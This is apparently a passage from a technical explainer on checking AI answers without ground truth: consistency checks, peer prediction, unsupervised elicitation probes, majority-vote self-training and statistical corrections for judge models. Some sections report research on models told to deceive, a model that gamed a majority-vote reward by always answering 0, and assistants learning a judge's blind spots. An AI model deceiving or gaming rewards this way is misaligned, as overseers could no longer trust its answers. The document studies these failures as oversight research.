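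Moving a model's forecasts to the nearest consistent set always lowers the total squared loss over the set, but it can increase the loss on the question the user asked. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its negation, the nearest consistent forecasts are 0.5 each. If the event happens, this change increases the loss on the event from 0.16 to 0.25 and reduces the loss on its negation from 0.36 to 0.25.

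### Consistent wrong answers in financial exams

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how many errors a consistency check misses on questions with known answers. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, an exam for market technicians, and a collection of calculations from financial tables. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as rewording them, translating them, reordering the options and adding irrelevant text, and wrote three variants for each. One kind of change reversed a question's meaning, so a consistent model had to change its answer.

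GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants. This produced 23,170 observations, each covering one question and one kind of change. The consistency score runs from 0, when all the answers differ, to 1, when they all agree, and Zhang and colleagues counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent:

| Group | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
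| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

A company that kept only the consistent answers would reduce its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% and lose about a tenth of its answers, but 60% of the errors would remain. In 77.7% of those cases, the model had given the same wrong answer to every variant, so asking again would be unlikely to expose the mistake. Errors were most often consistent in the calculations from financial tables, at 83%, compared with 48% on the easier analyst exam.

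The filter may be more useful for deciding what to audit. The 2,378 inconsistent observations contained 801 errors, while a random sample of that size would have contained about 207. But estimating the overall error rate still requires randomly auditing some of the consistent answers, because they contain most of the errors.

When Zhang and colleagues raised the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1, the share of all observations that were consistent but wrong fell only from 7.2% to 5.05%. They take this small drop as evidence that the errors are stable, but it is partly a result of their scoring formula. On a multiple-choice question, the score falls to 0.59 if one of four answers differs from the other three, so most thresholds between 0.6 and 1 should accept the same answers.

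Comparing the two models with each other did not solve the problem either. Of the 4,264 items both had answered, both gave consistent wrong answers on 159, about 3.5 times the 45 or so expected if their errors were independent. Some overlap is expected because hard questions tend to be hard for any model. Whatever the cause, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if errors were independent, which is also a problem for juries of judge models.

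These figures come from one field and from models that their developers have since replaced. The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 23,170 different questions.

### Paying respondents to predict one another

Since agreement is a poor sign of accuracy, rewarding it is risky. If a company paid its expense officers for agreeing with each other, an officer who expected most of her colleagues to approve a claim would have a reason to approve it too. Peer prediction, a payment rule meant to avoid this, scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's report, so an honest minority view can still earn the most.

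*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains the idea with product reviews. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience should lower her opinion of the product, but the chance that the next buyer has a good experience is still 54%. If the website paid her for matching the next review, she would do best to falsely report a good experience.

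Under peer prediction, the website uses her report $a_i$ to calculate the probability $g(a_j \mid a_i)$ of the other buyer's report $a_j$, and pays her

$$\ln g(a_j \mid a_i).$$

If she reports her bad experience, the website predicts a good review with probability 0.54, and her expected payment is −0.69. If she claims the experience was good, the website predicts a good review with probability 0.71, too high given what she knows, and her expected payment falls to −0.75. The website can add a constant to make the payments positive. Miller and colleagues prove that truth-telling is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that as long as the others are honest, each buyer expects a strictly lower payment if she lies.

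There is also an equilibrium in which every buyer reports a good experience regardless of what happened, since no buyer gains by deviating. Each receives ln 0.71, or −0.34, which is more than the −0.63 that honest buyers receive on average, even though the identical reports contain no information about the product.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) tries to make such strategies less attractive by changing the payments for yes-or-no reports so that truth-telling generally pays more than any other equilibrium. The organiser must know how the respondents' information is related. Without that knowledge, a large class of payment rules cannot make honesty pay strictly more than an agreement to relabel the answers, such as saying yes for no, according to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without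 Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016). The method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) asks respondents both to answer and to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

A more basic difficulty is that respondents can coordinate on something easy to observe. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, could all base their marks on length without reading the essays. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that when such a shortcut exists, no rule can guarantee that honest effort is the equilibrium with the highest reward if it uses only the respondents' reports and works without knowing how their information is distributed.

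Gao and colleagues propose instead checking each student's report against a trusted grader's mark with some fixed probability, and giving a flat reward when there is no check. If a check is likely enough, honest effort is each student's best choice whatever the others do. They show that this needs fewer trusted marks than any applicable form of peer prediction they knew of that also uses such marks. This is a strong argument for the expense company to focus on audits, since it can already audit answers at random.

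### Peer prediction with language models

Peer prediction remains of interest where no trusted grader is available. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several participant models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, estimates how likely each participant's answer is, with and without seeing another's. If $A_s$ is the answer to be scored, $A_t$ is another participant's answer and $\Pr_j$ is the probability given by expert $j$, the score is

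$$S_s = \sum_t \sum_j \left[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\right].$$

An answer that raises the expert's probability for another answer from 20% to 40% gets a score of ln 2, or about 0.69, from that comparison. If the expert already expects every participant to say yes, another yes scores zero.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. The proof assumes that all the models share the same beliefs about which answers tend to occur together. A weaker version allows their beliefs to differ if there are enough participants and experts. Neither version covers collusion. "Honest" here means a model reports the answer it privately holds, which may be false. If every participant had learned the same wrong rule about hotel laundry, reporting it would still be honest.

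Qiu and colleagues ran experiments on 37,079 questions and reserved the known answers for checking the results. They told some participants to deceive, then tested how well the scores separated honest from deceptive answers. An ordinary judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. They argue that a weak expert relies heavily on the answer it sees because it can't solve the problem itself, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more.

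The method was worse at identifying correct answers. The correlation between average scores and accuracy varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation with correctness never exceeded 0.19, while a 7-billion-parameter judge model reached 0.24.

Whether the scores favour honesty also depends on how many participants are deceptive. In one test with four participants, the scores favoured honesty when one was deceptive, but favoured deception when two or three were. Scores from a much smaller expert favoured honesty more reliably, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A company that doesn't know how many of its models share a fault therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which group to believe.

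### Validity tests for questions of value

Even a perfect reviewer could not supply a right answer to some questions. Economists face this problem when they ask people how much they would pay for cleaner rivers, because there is no market price to check the replies against. They have developed tests of whether such replies are credible, and Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied some of these tests to six language models.

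The most useful tests check what economists call theoretical validity, which means that answers respond to the things that should matter, and in the right direction. Tests of convergent validity check whether different ways of putting a question lead to the same conclusion. Economists also check whether people's answers match what they do with real money, but Alexander and Kling could not test this because a model doesn't spend money.

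The researchers used a published survey about water quality in three American river basins. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up that would cost it a fixed annual tax for five years. They varied the clean-up, the region, the household's income and the tax, which ranged from $20 to $3,000 a year, and collected 16,200 votes. Casting the model as an adviser makes a failure easier to interpret, because a person is entitled to odd preferences, but an adviser who would have the household pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more has made a mistake.

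Support should fall as the tax rises. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest models in the test, almost never voted yes at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some cases, but in five of eight comparisons their votes put a lower value on cleaning up a whole region than on cleaning up the local watershed inside it. Alexander and Kling did not swap the order of the yes and no options, so a tendency to say yes could explain some of the votes that did not change with price.

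The two newest models passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score. Yet one model's valuations averaged about four times those of the people who had taken the original survey, and the other's about six times. Both models' valuations also rose much faster with income than people's usually do. This does not prove the models wrong, because the human answers are uncertain too. Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass the tests by following a crude rule, such as offering a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance.

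The expense company could write similar tests for whether its policy is fair to part-time staff. If the assistant calls a $20 monthly shortfall unfair, it should also call a $40 shortfall unfair, all else equal. But the tests could not determine how large a shortfall is acceptable. The two researchers who gave importance different weights were both consistent, and they still preferred different proposals.

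## Generating the missing labels from the model itself

Consistency can expose mistakes in a model's answers, and some researchers also use it to produce the missing labels. They search for the set of answers that fits together best according to a language model, then treat those answers as correct. They hope that a model trained on huge amounts of text has already learned the right answers to many questions its overseers can't judge, and that right answers fit together better than wrong ones.

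### Contrast-consistent search

An early method reads answers from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". A small classifier called a probe converts the activations for each statement into a probability that the statement is true. If these probabilities are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss for the question is

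$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the confidence term, on the right, adds a loss of 0.25 for that probe. Training adjusts only the probe and uses no labels.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers began the prompts with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search did not fall. This suggested that a probe could recover information missing from the model's output.

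But the loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in a few lines. Let $h$ be 1 if an expense claim mentions a client and 0 if it does not. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has zero loss on every question, whatever the policy says. Swapping all the yeses and noes doesn't change the loss either, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever direction was more accurate on the test set. (They also describe a way to choose it without labels in principle.)

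Training finds whichever of these probes tracks the property that stands out most in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many training runs produced probes that sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe learned to predict Alice's opinion, much as the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude.

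### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement, that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set $D$ of labelled examples the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

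The sum measures mutual predictability using the probabilities of a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text. $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
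4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the score works:

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Contradictions | Probability of each label given the rest | Score with $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0 | 0.90 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0 | 0.60 | −102.2 |
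| False, true, true, false | 0 | 0.30 | −240.8 |
| All true | 2 | 0.95 | −12.3 |

The first row beats its exact reverse because the model has learned from text what "harmless" means. This gives ICM a way to tell true from false without a test set, which the loss of contrast-consistent search lacks. However, the highest score goes to calling everything true, since the penalty for two contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly:

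1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent ways of labelling the pair and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls by $\Delta$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks from 10 to 0.01 as the search goes on.

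Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and can return to an example to correct its label. The search needed two to four rounds per example.

Wen and colleagues then used the labels to train or prompt Llama 3.1 models, and compared the results with those from true labels, or from human ratings where the task was a matter of preference:

| Task | ICM labels | True or human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
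| Checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | not reported |

The last task is the closest to a query that reviewers can't judge, because people got it right only about 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, using a reward model built from ICM labels. Another reward model scored this assistant about as highly overall as one trained with human labels, but lower on maths and coding.

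"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" includes one task designed to make ICM fail. The "better" of two poems was whichever one mentioned the sun, a preference the model had no way to infer, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM would have just as much trouble recovering an expense officer's unwritten habits.

### Cheaper prompting and a failed replication

A model can reach much of this accuracy without the search. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had a model label some examples, then put those labels into the prompt for the next batch and repeated the process, removing contradictions after each round. This bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. Examples with random labels closed 53–93% of it, which suggests much of the gain comes from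 showing the model what kind of task it faces.

Bootstrapping also costs less. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the Alpaca task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell sharply to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Someone with the true labels could have stopped at the peak. They also point out that in TruthfulQA, the rule for judging whether labels were consistent came from the true labels, so some of the accuracy there may be due to leakage.

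The good results held for training sets of about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, training on true labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points. Training on self-generated labels raised it less, usually not at all, and in some runs accuracy collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a large training set teaches a model new things, whereas these methods can only draw out what it already knows.

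### Why the most coherent labels can be wrong

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain why such methods can work in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log probability that a pretrained model gives to the whole set, so the most coherent set is the one the model could compress into the fewest bits. They prove that when some true labels are available, favouring coherent answers gives a guarantee on worst-case accuracy, and that the guarantee is strongest when the model's probabilities are closest to the process that produced the true answers. They warn that this proof doesn't make coherence the best choice in practice. Their explanation of why coherence alone should work, with no explicit term for accuracy on labelled examples, is still a conjecture.

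The guarantee therefore depends on truth being easy for the model to predict. Suppose the expense company runs ICM on 1,000 questions, and two sets of labels contain no contradictions. One follows the policy. The other approves every claim under $100, a rule of thumb that many employees believe. (It passes the taxi test, since it never allows a fare while refusing a cheaper one.) If the model predicts each correct label from the rest with probability 0.90, and each rule-of-thumb label with probability 0.92, the rule of thumb has the higher mutual predictability, by

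$$1000 \times \ln\frac{0.92}{0.90} \approx 22.$$

With 10,000 questions the gap would be about 220, so more unlabelled data would only strengthen the preference for the wrong labels. The optimum of this kind of objective is the consistent pattern most salient to the model, which may not be the truth.

### Stress tests with competing patterns

The usual benchmarks make this condition easy to meet. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder benchmarks and tested contrast-consistent search, other probes and bootstrapped prompting on Llama 3.1 models. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it needs less compute, and they did not train models on the generated labels. Training on them might have given different results.

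In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. The researchers had chosen one solution at random and given it an irrelevant feature. When the prompt included a statement that a professor favoured that solution's answer, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. With extra punctuation, most lost less than five points, and with a change of tense, less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

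The same problem occurred with natural data. The researchers took political statements that fact-checkers had rated and asked for either the political leaning or the factual accuracy of each. Even when the prompt clearly asked about accuracy, every method except one group of combined probes gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual accuracy.

Another test concerned rare failures, which the expense company also faces because 96% of its assistant's answers are right. The task was to rank malicious sequences of computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones, after training on examples of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Scores were low even when only half the examples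 were safe. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, attributes this partly to salient but irrelevant features such as length.

On maths problems, probes trained only on wrong solutions did at least as well as probes trained on a balanced set, but probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no objective answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in scores came from differences among the maths solutions. This share is 100% if every political claim gets the same score, in the middle of the maths scores, and 50% if both kinds of claim have the same spread. It was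 below 60% for every method, including some that did well on the maths. Bootstrapping labelled all the politically liberal answers as correct. If the expense company used it to ask whether the policy is fair to part-time staff, the labels could look as certain as those for taxi fares.

### Easy labelled tasks and combined probes

Reviewers who can't label hard questions can often label easy ones. Easy-to-hard generalisation means training a model on the easy questions and hoping that it applies the same standard to the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on their other tasks. On the malicious commands, the probe scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model, the best result for any method without balanced data, because it never used the unbalanced examples. It scored only 0.67 with the smaller model.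 The probe's output also followed political leaning on questions about facts.

A reply in the comments on the post by Shrivastava and colleagues warns that training on easy data works poorly when the hard data differ enough from the easy data. If the expense officer labeled thousands of simple claims but no convincing forgeries, those labels would not rule out a human simulator.

The researchers tried two further remedies. One trained a single probe on both the easy labels and the contrast-consistent loss, so that the easy labels might rule out irrelevant patterns. The other combined the scores of at least 128 probes, in case truth was a salient pattern but not the most salient one. Only some of these combinations avoided detecting political leaning in the fact-checking test. But in a test of whether online comments were sexually explicit, the same combinations tended to detect toxicity instead.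 No remedy worked reliably on all the tests.

### Self-training on majority votes

A simpler way to generate labels is by majority vote. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers each unlabelled question many times, often 32, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training then rewards the answers that match the label.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why the label can be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability $\rho$. The chance that the majority of $m$ attempts differs from the answer the model usually gives is at most

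$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2},$$

which shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. But the usual answer may itself be wrong. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the majority of 31 attempts is wrong about 13% of the time, and the majority of 101 attempts about 2%. If $\rho$ is 0.4, those figures are 87% and 98%, so extra votes make things worse. The votes alone can't show which case applies.

Training can then entrench the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rewarding a wrong majority answer makes it more common, which increases its majority in the next round. Wrong majorities are also much more frequent on hard questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the majority answer is rewarded, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1 whether or not it is right.

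A model can also learn to give the same answer on every attempt without answering the question. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model trained this way on science questions answered 0 both to a question about dissolving sugar and to one about the top speed of a wheel. The right answers appeared in its reasoning, but it ended every attempt with 0 and received the full reward because the final answers matched.

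The standard method can raise accuracy without causing collapse. Wang and colleagues ran it with five small models on six tests. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 cases, fell in four and collapsed during training in three. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 74.0% to 79.5% on a set of maths problems, while a model about a fifth of its size fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on another. The two models that started with the highest average accuracy improved on all six tests, as one would expect if they had fewer wrong majority answers to reinforce.

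*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests why training can work despite many wrong labels. Each update combines the feedback from a whole batch of questions, so unrelated errors partly cancel out. On new problems where the majority had been wrong, training produced a correct majority about three times as often as simply voting again. Training on true labels still worked better. Also, a model that misreads the laundry rule will make the same mistake on every laundry claim, and those errors won't cancel out.

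Most of the newer remedies make the votes steadier or bring in outside information. Wang and colleagues' own method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best rival in 24 of the 30 cases, but collapsed in two. *ConsistRM* (2026) builds each label partly from the average of labels from earlier rounds, though averaging would not remove a mistake that the model makes in every round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that pass a check with a software tool, but this works only where a suitable tool exists.

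*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) replaces some of the voted labels with true ones and finds that choosing those examples well greatly reduces collapse. But in some of its comparisons, the researchers chose only from examples whose voted labels they already knew were wrong. A company would have to find those examples first. Rising agreement among the model's answers would be a poor guide, since in *From the Inside Out* (2026) it rose much faster when the model trained on votes than on true labels.

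### Choosing a method without labelled test data

Anyone who uses these methods has to choose one, decide which direction of a probe means "true", and decide when to stop. Researchers usually make these choices with true labels. Canavan and colleagues, for example, used labels to choose the direction of their unsupervised probes and the part of the network to read activations from. When Qiu, Ismail and colleagues optimised the coherence of a small model's answers to maths problems, its accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The average run had peaked at 46% about halfway through, but nobody could have found that peak without the answers.

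The expense officer could supply labels for some of these choices. If a probe is right 71% of the time in one direction and 29% in the other, 15 randomly chosen labels would be enough to identify the better direction about 96% of the time. Telling a method with 77% accuracy from one with 75% would take about 3,500 labels if their errors were independent. Self-generated labels could then be an inexpensive source of training data, with audits to detect a collapse.

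But people most want these methods for queries that the officer would misjudge, such as claims with forged receipts, where her labels can't guide the choice. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failures in such cases, for example when a company uses one of these methods to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice. They recommend testing methods on datasets that contain the difficulties expected in real use. A method that passes these tests could still fail on a difficulty that nobody thought to include.

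## Using a judge model and correcting its errors

The expense officer labels 2,000 answers a month, while a judge model could grade all one million. The company would give the judge the question, the policy, the details of the claim and the assistant's answer. The judge would then flag each answer it classifies as wrong.

Under a strict proxy definition, the judge's verdict is the reference label, so any answer the judge passes is optimal and the judge's mistakes count as correct. An assistant trained on those verdicts could reach zero loss by learning which errors the judge overlooks. The company would do better to keep the officer's verdict as the reference label and treat the judge's verdict as an imperfect measure of it. It can then estimate how far the judge's figures are from the officer's and correct the judge's figures.

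### The bias in a judge's error rate

Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Over a month, its verdicts are:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 32,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Right answers | 48,000 | 912,000 | 960,000 |
| All answers | 80,000 | 920,000 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 8% of answers as wrong, twice the true error rate of 4%. It wrongly flags only one in 20 right answers, but right answers are 24 times as common as wrong ones, so 60% of its flags are false alarms.

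Let $L$ be the true error rate, $t$ the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and $a$ the share of right answers that it flags. The reported rate is

$$p = tL + a(1-L) = a + (t-a)L.$$

This is the earlier formula for an officer who makes random mistakes, except that the judge has different error rates for right and wrong answers. If the assistant made no errors, the reported error rate would still be 5%. If its true error rate fell from 4% to 2%, the reported rate would fall only from 8% to 6.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below $a/(a + 1 - t)$, which is 20% here, and too low when it is above. For example, a true rate of 30% would be reported as 27.5%.

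Grading more answers does not remove the bias. With a million verdicts, the usual 95% interval runs from 7.95% to 8.05%, which excludes the true rate.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is informative, though developers often cite it in a judge's defense. This judge agrees with the officer on 94.4% of answers, but a judge that passed everything would agree with her on 96%, and one that flagged a random 4% would agree on 92.3%. The random judge would also give the correct error rate, although its verdicts contain no information about any answer. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that such useless judges exist at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

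Bias can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge answers the yes-or-no questions itself and marks an assistant wrong whenever their answers differ. The judge is right on 90% of questions. One assistant is right on all of those and on half of the rest, so its true accuracy is 95%, and it also agrees with the judge on 95% of questions. A second assistant is right on every question, so it agrees with the judge on only 90% and gets a lower score. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions when the assistants are right wherever the judge is right. They also used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank the ten best models on a general-knowledge exam, and the resulting order was far from correct.

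### Two corrections from a calibration sample

To correct the judge's figure, the company needs a calibration sample, a set of answers that both the officer and the judge have graded. The 2,000 answers she already audits at random can serve as this sample. If they match the month's traffic exactly, the judge flags 64 of the 80 wrong answers and 96 of the 1,920 right ones.

One correction inverts the formula for $p$. The sample gives $t$ = 64/80 = 0.80 and $a$ = 96/1,920 = 0.05, so

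$$L = \frac{p - a}{t - a} = \frac{0.08 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.04.$$

Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and introduced in a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for judge models.

The other correction, prediction-powered inference, needs only the judge's average error on the sample. Let $j_i$ be 1 if the judge flags answer $i$ and 0 if not, let $\ell_i$ be the 0–1 loss against the officer's verdict, and let $n$ be the number of human labels. The estimate is

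$$\hat{L} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(j_i - \ell_i).$$

The judge flagged 160 answers in the sample and the officer found 80 errors, so the judge's average error is 80/2,000, or 0.04. Subtracting that from 0.08 gives 0.04. With a random sample, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because any tendency to flag too much raises $\hat{p}$ and the average error equally.

Removing the bias adds noise, however. If the judge grades $N$ further answers, the variance of the estimate is

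$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(j)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(j - \ell)}{n}.$$

With a million verdicts, the left-hand term is negligible. The other term depends on $\mathrm{Var}(j - \ell)$. The judge raises a false alarm on 4.8% of answers and misses an error on 0.8%, so this variance is 0.056 − 0.04² = 0.0544, and with 2,000 labels the standard error is about 0.52 percentage points. The officer's labels alone have a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the company would get a better estimate by using only those labels.

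The plain correction does badly because it treats each flag as one whole error. In fact, 40% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 0.9% of passed ones, so a flag raises the probability of an error by only 39 percentage points. A tuned version of the method multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{L}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i + \lambda\left(\hat{p} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}j_i\right).$$

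This starts from the officer's error rate and adjusts it for luck in the draw. If the judge flags 8.5% of the sample but only 8% of the whole traffic, the sample probably contains slightly too many errors, and the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. With many verdicts, the best weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, j)}{\mathrm{Var}(j)} = \frac{0.0288}{0.0736} \approx 0.39,$$

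which is the same 39 points. In that example, the adjustment would be 0.39 × 0.5, or about 0.2 percentage points.

With the same 2,000 human labels and a million verdicts, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval | Human labels that would give the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.44 | 3.1% to 4.9% | 2,000 |
| Inverting the error rates | 0.68 | 2.7% to 5.3% | 830 |
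| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 0.52 | 3.0% to 5.0% | 1,400 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.37 | 3.3% to 4.7% | 2,800 |

The three corrections rank in the same order beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than inversion, and that for yes-or-no verdicts the tuned version has the lowest variance possible. Inversion does worse because it uses the officer's labels to estimate $t$ and $a$ but ignores how many errors she found, and then divides by 0.75, which magnifies any mistake.

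Both methods correct the judge towards the officer's verdict, even when she is wrong. Suppose the assistant approves claims with forged receipts, and the judge flags them but the officer misses the forgeries. Her labels will make those flags look like false alarms, and the correction will subtract them.

### How many labels a judge can save

The gain from the tuned method depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the officer's. Its variance is $(1 - \rho^2)$ times the variance from human labels alone, so the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by

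$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

For the expense judge, $\rho^2$ is 0.29 and the factor is 1.42. More verdicts cannot raise the factor, because the formula already assumes an unlimited number of them.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor cannot exceed 2 if the judge agrees with the reference label at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, no unbiased method can save more than half the labels. The expense judge meets this condition because it judges 94.4% of the answers correctly, while the assistant answers 96% of the questions correctly.

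A short argument shows where the limit comes from. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the assistant, its false alarms plus its missed errors are at least as numerous as the assistant's errors. Taking the missed errors away from both sides leaves false alarms at least as numerous as correct flags, so at most half of the flagged answers are wrong. Let $f$ be the share of answers that the judge flags, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the error rates among flagged and passed answers. The variance that remains once the verdicts are known is

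$$f\,r_1(1-r_1) + (1-f)\,r_0(1-r_0).$$

Neither error rate is above one half, so even the judge's strongest evidence against an answer leaves it no more likely to be wrong than right. It also follows that $1 - r_1$ and $1 - r_0$ are both at least one half. The sum is therefore at least $L/2$, which is more than half of the original variance, $L(1-L)$.

The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the assistant, the factor can be as high as $2/\varepsilon$. A better judge that still catches 80% of wrong answers but flags only 1% of right ones would make 0.44 times as many mistakes as the assistant, so the limit would be about 4.5. The actual factor would be 2.5, making 2,000 labels worth about 5,000. Reducing false alarms therefore helps a lot when the assistant is usually right.

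In practice the savings have been smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings factor for several judges on the general-knowledge exam and on a test of chatbot replies. It stayed below 2 except when the strongest judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it was still below 2 when a judge graded a stronger model. The models were from 2024, but the theorem applies equally to newer ones.

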